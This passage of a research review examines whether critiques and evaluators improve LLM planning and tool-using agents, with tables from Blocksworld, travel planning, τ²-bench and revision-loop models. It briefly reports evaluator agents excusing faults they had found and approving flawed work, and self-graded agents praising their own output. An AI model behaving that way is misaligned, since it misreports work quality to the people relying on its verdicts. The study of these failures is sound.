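| Problem set | First plan | Self-critique | VAL in the loop | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
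| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

Both the planner and the evaluator limited accuracy. In the hard Logistics set, even VAL raised accuracy to only 38.8%, so the main obstacle was that the planner rarely found a correct plan. In the larger Blocksworld set, VAL raised the same planner's accuracy to 92.7%, so the 13 points lost with self-critique were mostly due to evaluator errors, nearly all of them false acceptances. In Mini-Grid, long problem descriptions also sometimes filled the prompt and ended the loop early.

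Bohnet and colleagues removed the instructions from the evaluator's prompt one after another to find out which mattered. They used 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, and about 56% of the first plans were correct.

| Evaluator's instructions | Accuracy after ten rounds | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Domain definition and three-part check of every action | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| The same without the domain definition | 74.4% | 5,800 |
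| Also without the three-part check | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| Also without the instruction to verify each action | 57.5% | 3,400 |

With the last prompt, which still asked the model to reason through the plan, self-critique was almost useless. Each pass takes one call to plan and one to evaluate, so the number of calls works out to about three passes per problem with the full prompt and about 1.7 with the barest prompt. This suggests that the loop ended sooner because the evaluator was accepting wrong plans.

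These experiments show that Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge many plans nearly as well as VAL. It is unclear whether its critiques helped the planner, because the experiments did not test whether the planner would have done as well with the same number of fresh attempts and the same judge.

### Exact critics inside the loop

In their LLM-Modulo framework, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using exact programs to evaluate plans. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on travel planning and scheduling. One test had 180 requests for itineraries that met a budget and other constraints. The critics were the benchmark's own grading programs, and a typical critique was that a chosen apartment required a longer minimum stay. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.4% to 25.0%.

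About three quarters of the requests still ended without an acceptable itinerary. But the system could detect those failures, whereas a planner working alone would have returned a wrong itinerary for more than 90% of requests. For many users, being able to detect failures is a bigger improvement than the extra successes.

The gain varied a lot between tasks. GPT-4o's score rose from 3.4% to 40.0% on planning trips through several cities, from 49.1% to 59.8% on arranging meetings with friends, and from 56.1% to 83.3% on finding a free slot in several people's calendars.

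Gundawar and colleagues also varied parts of the loop and got results similar to those from Blocksworld. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse with feedback that only marked its answer wrong than with feedback that identified the actual conflict. Giving it only the first conflict worked about as well as giving it the full list. Adding earlier wrong answers to the prompt helped, but adding the critiques of those answers made no significant difference.

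Two other changes had larger effects. Requiring the model to propose several answers in each round raised its calendar accuracy after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, which again suggests that much of the benefit of a loop comes from the number of candidates. In travel planning, deleting accommodation from the prompt once a critic had ruled it out raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2% to 12.7%.

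*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) combines VAL with a plan recogniser, a program that infers the likely goal of a sequence of actions. If the inferred goal differs from the real one, the planner receives the mismatch as feedback along with VAL's errors. The planner can revise its plan up to five times.

| Planner | Blocksworld, one attempt | Blocksworld, with feedback | Mystery, one attempt | Mystery, with feedback |
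|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100.0% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

Feedback helped most when the planner could already solve some of the problems. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, had almost no room to improve in ordinary Blocksworld but gained 22 points on the disguised version. The other two models could not solve any disguised problems without feedback, and correct feedback barely helped them.

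Feedback probably contributes less than the full 34-point gain for GPT-4o, because the baseline had one attempt and the loop had up to six. In a separate breakdown of the system's parts, GPT-4o started at 53.3%, reached 55.0% with a clearer English description of the problem, and reached 69.5% with feedback. The feedback and the extra attempts together therefore added 14.5 points.

### A trained reviser and a causal critique

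Liu, Zhao and colleagues described the most elaborate of these systems in *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (November 2026). They trained one nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to write plans and another to revise them. The evaluator is a program that uses VAL to find the failure, then looks for its cause by tracing which action was supposed to satisfy each precondition.

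The program distinguishes three causes of an unmet condition: no action supplies it, the action that supplies it comes too late, or another action undoes it before the plan needs it. This addresses the weakness of the critique in the three-block example, where the reviser inserted "unstack yellow" after the plan had already put blue on yellow. A simulator reports only that yellow is not clear. A causal critique would add that yellow was clear at the start and that stacking blue on it changed this, which would show the reviser which two steps to reorder.

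Liu and colleagues tested the system on 480 problems from eight domains, and about 80 actions or fewer were enough for two-thirds of the problems. The share of problems with correct plans rose from 81.67% before revision to 85.21%, 88.33% and 90.83% after one, two and three rounds. The loop repaired 44 of the 88 plans that were wrong at first, and it couldn't damage correct plans because it revised only those that VAL had rejected.

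Revision added 20 points in the Miconic domain, a puzzle about lifts and passengers, and 18 in Logistics, but less than two in Satellite, where 95% of first plans were already correct.

Training contributed much more than revision. Before training, the same Qwen model solved 32.9% of the problems when it reasoned step by step. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) notes that most systems use VAL to filter or repair plans, but rarely as a training signal. Liu and colleagues used it for both revision and training. Their final system solved only seven more problems than Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model that solved 89.38% without special training or a revision loop.

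They compared three ways of revising the same first plans, using comparable critiques. Editing only the affected steps repaired 44 plans, rewriting the whole plan repaired 32, and rewriting both the reasoning and the plan repaired 35. Rewriting was ahead after the first round but improved little afterwards. This is decent evidence for local edits, at least with a reviser trained to make them. But all three revisers read critiques, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 88 wrong plans the planner would have corrected in three fresh attempts.

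Local edits can also save computation. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses about 250 lines of rules to check the plans of a simulated household robot. One rule requires the robot to open a container before putting anything in it. When a step fails, the planner rewrites only the remaining steps of the current subgoal. When the researchers deliberately caused failures, this method recovered as reliably as replanning the whole task and used 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer model calls.

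### Critics without an exact verdict

Two other studies from 2026 found little or no benefit from interaction and critique. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) tested four older models on 50 tasks described in ordinary English, ten of which had no solution. A hidden PDDL model of each task was used to check whether every action was legal and whether the plan reached the goal.

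Some systems had to submit a complete plan. Others acted one step at a time, and an illegal action ended the attempt. The baseline for the step-by-step systems was ReAct, in which a model alternates between writing a line of reasoning and taking an action. A version of Reflexion added written lessons during the attempt, and a third design had a critic review every action before the model took it. The table gives success rates on the 40 solvable tasks.

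| Model | Complete plan, one attempt | Complete plan, Self-Refine | ReAct | ReAct with Reflexion | ReAct with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 57.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

No critique or reflection design significantly beat its baseline after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is sensible, because a few of many comparisons will look significant by chance. But with only 40 tasks, a difference had to be at least 25 percentage points for complete plans, or 22.5 for step-by-step action, to remain significant, so the tests would have missed a real improvement of ten points. The table is more informative than these tests, because it shows that neither addition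 to ReAct raised any model's success rate.

The designs were also weak versions of the methods they were named after. The Self-Refine evaluator could report only mechanical faults, such as an unknown name or a badly formatted action, and could not object that a block was covered. Reflexion got no second attempt and wrote lessons only after malformed commands. The critic was the same model reading the same history, with no tools. Illegal actions ended 66% of the attempts with a critic and 67% without one. The critic used up the budget in more attempts, with 15.0% running out of time compared with 0.6% for ReAct alone. It also recognised none of the unsolvable tasks.

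The models could query the current state at any time and get correct information, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions.

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (March 2026) gave a model much better information and still found only a small gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld problems. In one setting, it wrote complete plans without feedback, starting over after each failure until a validator accepted one. In the other, it took one action at a time in a simulator that reported the new state, and it could start over at any point.

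Fresh attempts solved 65 problems and the simulator setting solved 68. Each setting ran once, so the three-problem difference could easily be due to chance. The simulator setting used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem as fresh attempts. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved 87 in the same time.

Göbel and colleagues argue that the feedback was "self-assessed". The simulator confirmed that an action was legal, but the model had to judge its own progress toward the goal. It gave up on six problems it judged unsolvable, but fresh attempts solved four of them. The label is a little misleading, because the reports about each state were external and correct. The model lacked any measure of progress. The researchers suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, which would test their explanation directly.

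### Why the findings conflict

Changing the wording of the problem and the critique prompt was enough to turn a negligible gain from self-critique into a large one for Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Bohnet and colleagues gave the model the older English problem descriptions and the basic critique template from Stechly and colleagues, self-critique raised its accuracy from 18.5% to 19.2%. With problems in PDDL and a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, self-critique raised it from 39.2% to 65.0%. This counts against the explanation that Gemini did well at self-critique where GPT-4 did poorly because it is a better model.

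Model strength still matters. The evaluator has to be capable of following the procedure. In Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both gained about 21 points from the detailed prompt, while Gemma 2, a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, gained nothing. The planner also has to get some plans wrong at first but be able to improve them on another attempt. Current leading models solve most small Blocksworld problems at the first attempt, so these problems no longer reveal much about whether critique helps them. None of these studies tested self-critique with a leading model of 2026.

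The results also conflict partly because the verdicts come from different sources. VAL accepts every correct plan and rejects every wrong one, so when it gives the verdict, even useless critiques can do little harm beyond wasting attempts. Without VAL, accuracy depends on the evaluator's errors, which is why the same GPT-4 planner could fall to 0% on Mystery Blocksworld with its own verdicts and reach 10% with VAL's.

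The remaining difference lies in what each experimenter used as a baseline.

| Study and evaluator | Baseline | Baseline result | With critique or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohnet and colleagues, self-critique with voting | One attempt | 49.8% | 89.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, VAL and plan recogniser, GPT-4o | One attempt | 35.5% | 69.5% |
| Gundawar and colleagues, exact travel critics, GPT-4o | One attempt | 8.3% | 23.9% |
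| Liu and colleagues, causal critique | One attempt | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Stechly and colleagues, VAL's first error | 15 fresh attempts, judged by VAL | 68% | 87% |
| Göbel and colleagues, simulator | Fresh attempts for the same time | 63.7% | 66.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, self-critique, untrained Qwen | Vote among three answers | 45.8% | 34.8% |

Every comparison against a single attempt shows a gain of 9 to 40 points. When the baseline also had several attempts, the results range from a gain of 19 points to a loss of 11. This second group includes the railway puzzles of Li and colleagues, where fresh attempts worked as well as detailed feedback.

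In the tests by Stechly and colleagues and by Göbel and colleagues, fresh attempts used fewer tokens than the critique loop, so an equal token budget would have allowed more of them. But more attempts might not have helped much, since GPT-4 gained only four points between 15 and 25 attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had typically failed 15 times on the problems it never solved.

The best evidence for critique is therefore GPT-4's 19-point gain from VAL's error messages, which come from an exact program rather than a language model. Critiques written by a language model have not yet been compared with fresh attempts where the comparison would be most informative, in the setup of Bohnet and colleagues. An experimenter could keep their action-by-action evaluator as the judge but have the planner try again from the original prompt, without seeing the critiques. If accuracy stayed near 89%, the evaluator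 would be helping by recognising correct plans, and a designer could drop the critiques.

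## Does an evaluator help with software and tool-using tasks?

VAL can determine whether a tower of blocks meets its goal because the goal is a short list of facts. A request to build a music program for a web browser has no such list. Developers can test parts of the program, but a wrong result can pass their tests. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a database task in which a model's query printed the right rows, but two of the columns held text instead of integers, an error that comparing only the printed output would have missed.

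The specification may also be wrong. If a model misunderstands a one-sentence request when expanding it into a list of requirements, an evaluator that checks against the list will approve a product that meets those requirements but isn't what the user asked for. Joshi and colleagues try to prevent this by having their evaluator refer to the user's original request instead of relying on the planner's interpretation.

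### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, the engineer Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a system of three agents that builds whole applications. A harness is the software around a model that organises its work.

The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those would affect everything built on them. The generator writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and also acts as the reviser. The evaluator uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running program as a user would. It also checks the server's responses and the database.

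Because the specification is too general to test directly, before each sprint the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. The two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". In one project, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for a game's level editor. After the sprint, the evaluator tests the work against the contract's criteria, reports bugs, and grades the work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator receives a detailed account of the faults.

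Rajasekaran compared this system with a single agent on a request for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full system took six hours and cost $200. In the single agent's program, characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the code connecting the characters to the game was broken. The full system produced a game that Rajasekaran could play, although it had two faults: the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way.

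It is hard to say how much of this difference came from the evaluator, because the planner had also turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, far more than the single agent attempted. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best program, which would have been a fairer comparison. The article is an engineering report on a few builds judged by the system's designer, not a controlled trial.

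### Faults found and then excused

In early runs, the evaluator identified real faults but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt to correct them. The grading became reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

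More testing would help with the missed bugs, but it would not stop an evaluator from passing work after finding a fault in it. Minimum grades are only a partial safeguard, because the evaluator also assigns the grades. Rajasekaran's main remedy was to keep the evaluator separate from the generator, because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it. Making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

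Rajasekaran first used this kind of loop to design web pages, with 5 to 15 rounds for each page. The scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A loop that always returns its latest version can therefore discard the best one. The designs also tended to become more complicated from round to round.

The generator's prompt included the evaluator's grading criteria, and its first versions, written before any critique, were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. A team could therefore get part of the benefit by giving the criteria to a single agent.

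### When the model no longer needs the check

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while this work was under way. Rajasekaran then removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the program only at the end of a build. The evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the new model could already do reliably, but it still helped with the parts of a build at the limit of the model's ability.

One of these later builds was a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator first reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After the generator worked on these problems, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The evaluator could not hear the music, so its feedback on musical taste was less useful.

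Later evidence fits this pattern. Joshi and colleagues at Spine AI tested a similar system with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. On 74 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 solved 81.1% without the system and 82.4% with it, a difference of one task. It solved all nine command-line tasks either way, so an evaluator had nothing to improve. The system also solved 81.1% of the programming tasks with the older Claude Opus 4.8 doing the work, but the researchers did not test Opus 4.8 alone on those tasks for comparison.

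The same system had a larger but very uneven effect on 53 clinical questions, which have no tests to pass. The average score rose by 19.9 points, but five questions accounted for 12.8 of those points, and the median change was a loss of 1.5 points. The average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $2.13.

In the study, checking repaired some results and damaged others. In one task, a model had to read embossed text from a printer's movement instructions, and it wrote a capital Z instead of a lowercase one. The evaluator redrew the letter from the original instructions, noticed the error and asked for only that letter to be changed. In another task, extra verification with keyboard and restart tests disrupted a Windows desktop that had been working. A worker agent restored the expected picture on the screen but reported that the interface was still stuck. The benchmark's official checks passed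 it anyway. An evaluator that operates a program can break it, which VAL cannot do because it only reads a plan.

*EdgeBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on tasks with a 12-hour limit. One setup repeatedly restarted the agent and added a judge's feedback to its progress notes. It often did better than a single continuous session, though not on every task or with every model. The gain could have come from the fresh starts, the notes, or the feedback.

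### Testing the parts separately

All of these systems combine an evaluator with other changes. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested several components one at a time on τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer requests and change database records. A hidden program checks the outcome. Six models, including Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted 16 retail tasks up to three times each.

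| Added component | Correct results | Wrong results accepted | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 58.3% | 1.4 cents |
| Evaluator with repair during the task | 36.2% | 57.0% | 2.7 cents |
| Final check without repair | 40.2% | 21.0% | 1.6 cents |
| Plan written in advance by a person | 48.1% | 50.2% | 1.4 cents |
| All components together | 35.9% | 18.3% | 7.4 cents |

The evaluator with repair doubled the cost and did not raise the success rate. A good plan at the start helped more than any later criticism did. (The final check ran after the hidden program had scored the result, so it cannot have caused the small rise from 37.9% to 40.2%.)

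The final check reduced false acceptances even though it used the same model as the agent, read at most the last eight messages and could not look at the database. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 right ones. In a smaller test on airline tasks, it again rejected 61% of the wrong results, but also 7 of the 17 right ones. A rejection at this stage only warns the user, because the agent may already have issued a refund or cancelled an order.

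The retail figures also suggest why an evaluator loses value as the agent improves. Suppose an agent gets 950 of 1,000 tasks right and the final check keeps the same error rates. It would reject about 30 of the 50 wrong results and about 165 of the 950 right ones, so about 85% of its rejections would be mistaken, compared with 16% in the experiment. The evaluator has to become more accurate as the agent does, or most of its rejections will be of correct work.

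Better evidence can make an evaluator more accurate. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes an evaluator that runs separately from the agent and reads the database and version history directly. If the agent writes that "the metrics improved", this evaluator can look up the metrics instead of relying only on the conversation.

Another approach is to have a model write a checking program for each task. In *VeriEvolve* (2026), these programs agreed with an external verifier on 113 of 122 results that were not used to build them. They accepted three results that the verifier rejected. *VeriEvolve* also used that verifier to decide which checking programs were good enough to use, so a team without an external verifier should expect somewhat lower agreement.

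### One critique before the agent acts

The clearest evidence that a critique can improve a tool-using plan comes from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, June 2026). Most of the benchmark rates plans without running them, but the paper also includes an experiment with 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, another simulated environment for tool use. In the first condition, each model wrote a plan and carried it out. In the second, the model received one critique of that same plan, revised it and carried out the new version, with everything else unchanged. In the third, the model had no plan.

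| Benchmark and model | No plan | First plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox, GPT-4o | 76.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox, Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.7 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench, Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The ToolSandbox scores are percentages that measure how closely the agent's actions matched a reference, and the τ²-bench scores are average rewards. Revision raised the score in all six comparisons, by 3.4 to 5.5 points on ToolSandbox and 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench.

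The evaluator behind these gains, Gemini 3 Pro, was a stronger model than any of the three planners. It also seems to have had information about the correct solution, since Sun and colleagues told it not to leak answers and note that the planner had no access to the "hidden supervision". A team with a new task wouldn't have such information to give its evaluator. The evaluator's access to this information may be why critique helped here but not in the retail experiment of Zhang, Xu and Chen, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks, and the retail evaluator worked during the task instead of before it. Sun and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show how much the planners would have gained from revising their plans without a critique, or from a fresh attempt.

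The plans' correctness ratings improved much more than task performance did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on τ²-bench, the share of plans that a model judged correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the average reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.69.

In a separate experiment, Sun and colleagues compared self-critique with critique from another model, using six open models as planners. Some critiques followed a list of six error types: misunderstanding the goal, leaving the task incomplete, breaking a constraint, using faulty logic, misusing a tool, and inventing facts. The planners either wrote a complete plan or chose only the next few actions after seeing the results so far. The table gives the average percentage-point change in the share of plans judged correct.

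| Source of the critique | Complete plans | Next few actions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no error list | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| Same model, with error list | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| Separate critic, no error list | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| Separate critic, with error list | +30.8 | +4.7 |

The error list greatly improved self-critique of complete plans, much as the instruction to check every action did for Bohnet and colleagues in Blocksworld. But when the planner was choosing only its next few actions, self-critique usually made its choices worse. Sun and colleagues attribute this to over-correction, saying that the planner already had recent feedback from its tools and that further reflection led it to abandon good choices or invent alternatives. A model rated all of these plans and no one executed them, so the large gains for complete plans may shrink in practice, as they did on τ²-bench.

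### Replanning on live websites

A planner that has never visited a website has to guess what its pages contain. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) examined whether agents could replace those guesses after exploring the site, using 104 tasks on live websites. An agent wrote a list of subgoals, carried them out with clicks and searches, and used a model to check whether each one had succeeded. After repeated failures on a subgoal, the agent could replan once, either continuing from the last success or starting over.

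One round of replanning substantially raised the share of subgoals completed and overall success for GPT-5 nano, the main model in the study. The revised plans were less like human plans than the original plans were. For plans in ordinary English, exact matches to human steps fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. For plans in a form of PDDL, they fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The plans did not necessarily get worse, because agents continuing an old plan were instructed to list only the remaining steps, so a comparison with the full human plan could count completed steps as missing.

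Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning. It was also the weakest of the three models at carrying out plans, and 41.2% of its actions changed nothing on the page. Even with plans written by people, GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks. In one task, an agent had to find deals at a particular amusement park but failed three times to select the park from a menu. The evaluator correctly reported that the agent had never selected it. Such a report can prompt the planner to try a different route, but it does not make the agent better at using menus.

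The output of the model that checked subgoals matched a human check in 41 of 50 cases, and that of the model that judged final success matched in 43 of 50. Aghzal and colleagues compared results before and after replanning, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempt.

### Revising plans without running them

Some loops revise tool-use plans purely as text. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (Nathan, Guha and Kumar, 2026) studied plans for answering questions about customer calls, such as how professionalism scores compare with scores for following resolution procedures in unresolved calls where the mood improved. A plan might search a database, search the call transcripts and then combine the results. GPT-4o evaluated each step and labelled problems, such as a wrong tool or a repeated detail. GPT-4o then edited the plan using a second prompt. The loop ended when a full pass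 changed nothing, or after four passes.

Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, wrote the first plans, and a judge model compared the plans with human-verified reference plans. After revision, the number rated good or better rose from 172 of 500 to 198, and the number rated very good or better rose from 68 to 114. But 254 plans were still rated bad or worse, compared with 262 before. The loop mostly improved plans that were already fairly close to the reference and fixed few of the others.

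In the same study, about 58% of the plans GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt were good or better, compared with about 40% of Nova Lite's plans after GPT-4o had criticised and edited them. The comparison is rough because the two results come from separate evaluations, but it suggests that a team with a strong model and a weak one should try the strong model as the planner before using it to correct the weak one.

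Nathan and colleagues also tested, on 200 questions, whether better plans led to better answers. A system that followed plans written or corrected by people had a win rate of 58.7%, compared with 42.75% without a plan and 33.33% with plans written by models. A mediocre plan can therefore be worse than none, even if revision has improved it. The researchers did not run the plans from before and after the revision loop, so it is not known whether four passes of criticism would have made Nova Lite's plans worth following.

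## How do errors build up over rounds and steps?

Some revisions repair wrong plans and others damage right ones, but the success rates before and after a loop show only the net effect. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, counted both kinds of change on 500 arithmetic problems. A small language model answered each problem alone, then again after reading another model's worked solution. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and replaced only 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

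Llama 3.2 began with only 81 wrong answers but changed 114 correct answers to wrong ones during revision, so it would have ended up less accurate even if it had corrected all 81. When a planner is usually right, revision can make more answers wrong than there are errors to fix.

### When the reviser rewrites every plan

Let *Q* be the share of plans that are valid, α the probability that a revision repairs a wrong plan, and β the probability that a revision damages a right one. Suppose the reviser rewrites every plan in every round, whatever the evaluator's verdict. The valid plans in the next round are the right ones that survived revision plus the wrong ones that the reviser repaired:

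*Q*′ = *Q*(1 − β) + (1 − *Q*)α

Suppose the reviser repairs a fraction α = 0.3 of invalid plans and breaks a fraction β = 0.2 of valid ones. If a planner produces 50 valid plans out of 100, the first revision breaks 10 and repairs 15, which raises the number of valid plans to 55. If another planner produces 80 valid plans out of 100, the same reviser breaks 16 and repairs 6, which lowers the number to 70.

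| Valid plans out of 100 | At first | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker planner | 50 | 55 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| Stronger planner | 80 | 70 | 65 | 62.5 | 61.3 |

Both rows approach 60. The share stops changing when repairs and damage are equal, so that (1 − *Q*)α = *Q*β. Solving for *Q* gives the limit:

*Q*\* = α / (α + β) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

Each revision multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − α − β, which is 0.5 here. The limit does not depend on the starting quality, so enough compulsory revision erases the advantage of a better planner.

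Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation, but they call the chance of keeping a right answer "confidence" (1 − β) and the chance of correcting a wrong one "critique" (α). They tested it by running five rounds of self-correction with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In each round, the model saw the question again with only its latest answer. The rates from a single round closely predicted the accuracy curve over all five rounds. When the researchers artificially set Llama 3's starting accuracy at levels from 0% to 100%, its final accuracy was always the same.

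Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy fell towards the limit when the prompt "Are you sure?" led Llama 3 to abandon right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. They go too far in writing that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-correction without outside feedback. The limit is low only if the reviser damages many right answers relative to the wrong ones it repairs. If α stayed at 0.3 but β were 0.02, the limit would be 94%.

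The equation also shows that a single revision helps only if α exceeds β multiplied by *Q*/(1 − *Q*). Reitich points out that this multiplier is 3 when 75% of the first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a reviser that damages one right plan in 20 has to repair 19 of every 20 wrong ones to keep accuracy from falling. A revision loop that helped one planner can therefore harm a more accurate one, even if the reviser is no worse.

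Published accuracies are often not enough to check this condition. Reitich re-examined a test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 mathematics problems, and the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Those totals are consistent with GPT-4 correcting anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, and making between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. To measure α and β, an experimenter has to record whether each answer was right before and after the revision.

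### When acceptance ends the loop

Most loops send only rejected plans to the reviser. Suppose again that 50 of 100 plans are valid, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and that the evaluator accepts 20% of invalid plans and rejects 10% of valid ones.

In the first round, the evaluator accepts 45 of the 50 valid plans and 10 of the 50 wrong ones. The reviser receives the other 5 valid plans and 40 wrong ones. It leaves 4 of the valid plans intact and repairs 12 of the wrong ones, so the second round starts with 16 valid plans and 29 wrong ones. These fractions are averages. The same calculation gives the counts for the third round, and the loop ends after the third verdict without another revision.

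| Round | Valid plans judged | Wrong plans judged | Valid plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | Wrong share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 10 | 10 / 55 = 18% |
| 2 | 16 | 29 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 5.8 / 20.2 = 29% |
| 3 | 8.2 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 / 10.7 = 31% |
| Total | | | 66.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 / 85.9 = 22% |

After three rounds, the evaluator has accepted about 67 valid plans and 19 wrong ones, and 14 plans remain rejected. Its accuracy is the same in the third round as in the first, but its approvals are less reliable. Most valid plans are accepted early and leave the loop, so the share of wrong plans among those it evaluates rises from 50% to 64% and then 67%. It still accepts a fifth of the wrong plans each round, so wrong plans make up a larger share of those it accepts.

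If the loop ran until the evaluator accepted every plan, it would return 76.5 valid plans and 23.5 invalid ones. This is better than the limit of 60 valid plans under compulsory revision, because the evaluator accepts most valid plans before they can be revised. The next table compares the possible arrangements for both planners, with two revisions wherever there is a reviser.

| Valid / wrong plans returned, out of 100 | Planner starting at 50 | Planner starting at 80 |
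|---|---|---|
| No evaluator and no revision | 50 / 50 | 80 / 20 |
| Compulsory revision | 57.5 / 42.5 | 65 / 35 |
| Evaluator with the error rates above | 67 / 19, with 14 still rejected | 86 / 8, with 6 still rejected |
| Exact checker | 75.5 / 0, with 24.5 still rejected | 90 / 0, with 10 still rejected |

For the stronger planner, even an evaluator with substantial error rates makes a harmful reviser useful. This benefit depends on the loop following the evaluator's verdicts and on all four rates staying the same from round to round.

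### Forced revision in practice

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, July 2026) measured repair and damage in loops that revised every answer for five rounds. The models had three to eight billion parameters, and in most cases the same model served as planner, evaluator and reviser. The tasks were mathematics problems, short programs and calls to software tools, so the "plan" was usually a worked solution.

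With an ordinary prompt, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model's share of valid answers on grade-school mathematics rose from 74.0% to 87.5%. Wu and colleagues then altered a number or condition in the reviser's copy of the problem while the evaluator kept the original. In this stress test, the same model's share of valid answers fell from 70.0% to 11.6%.

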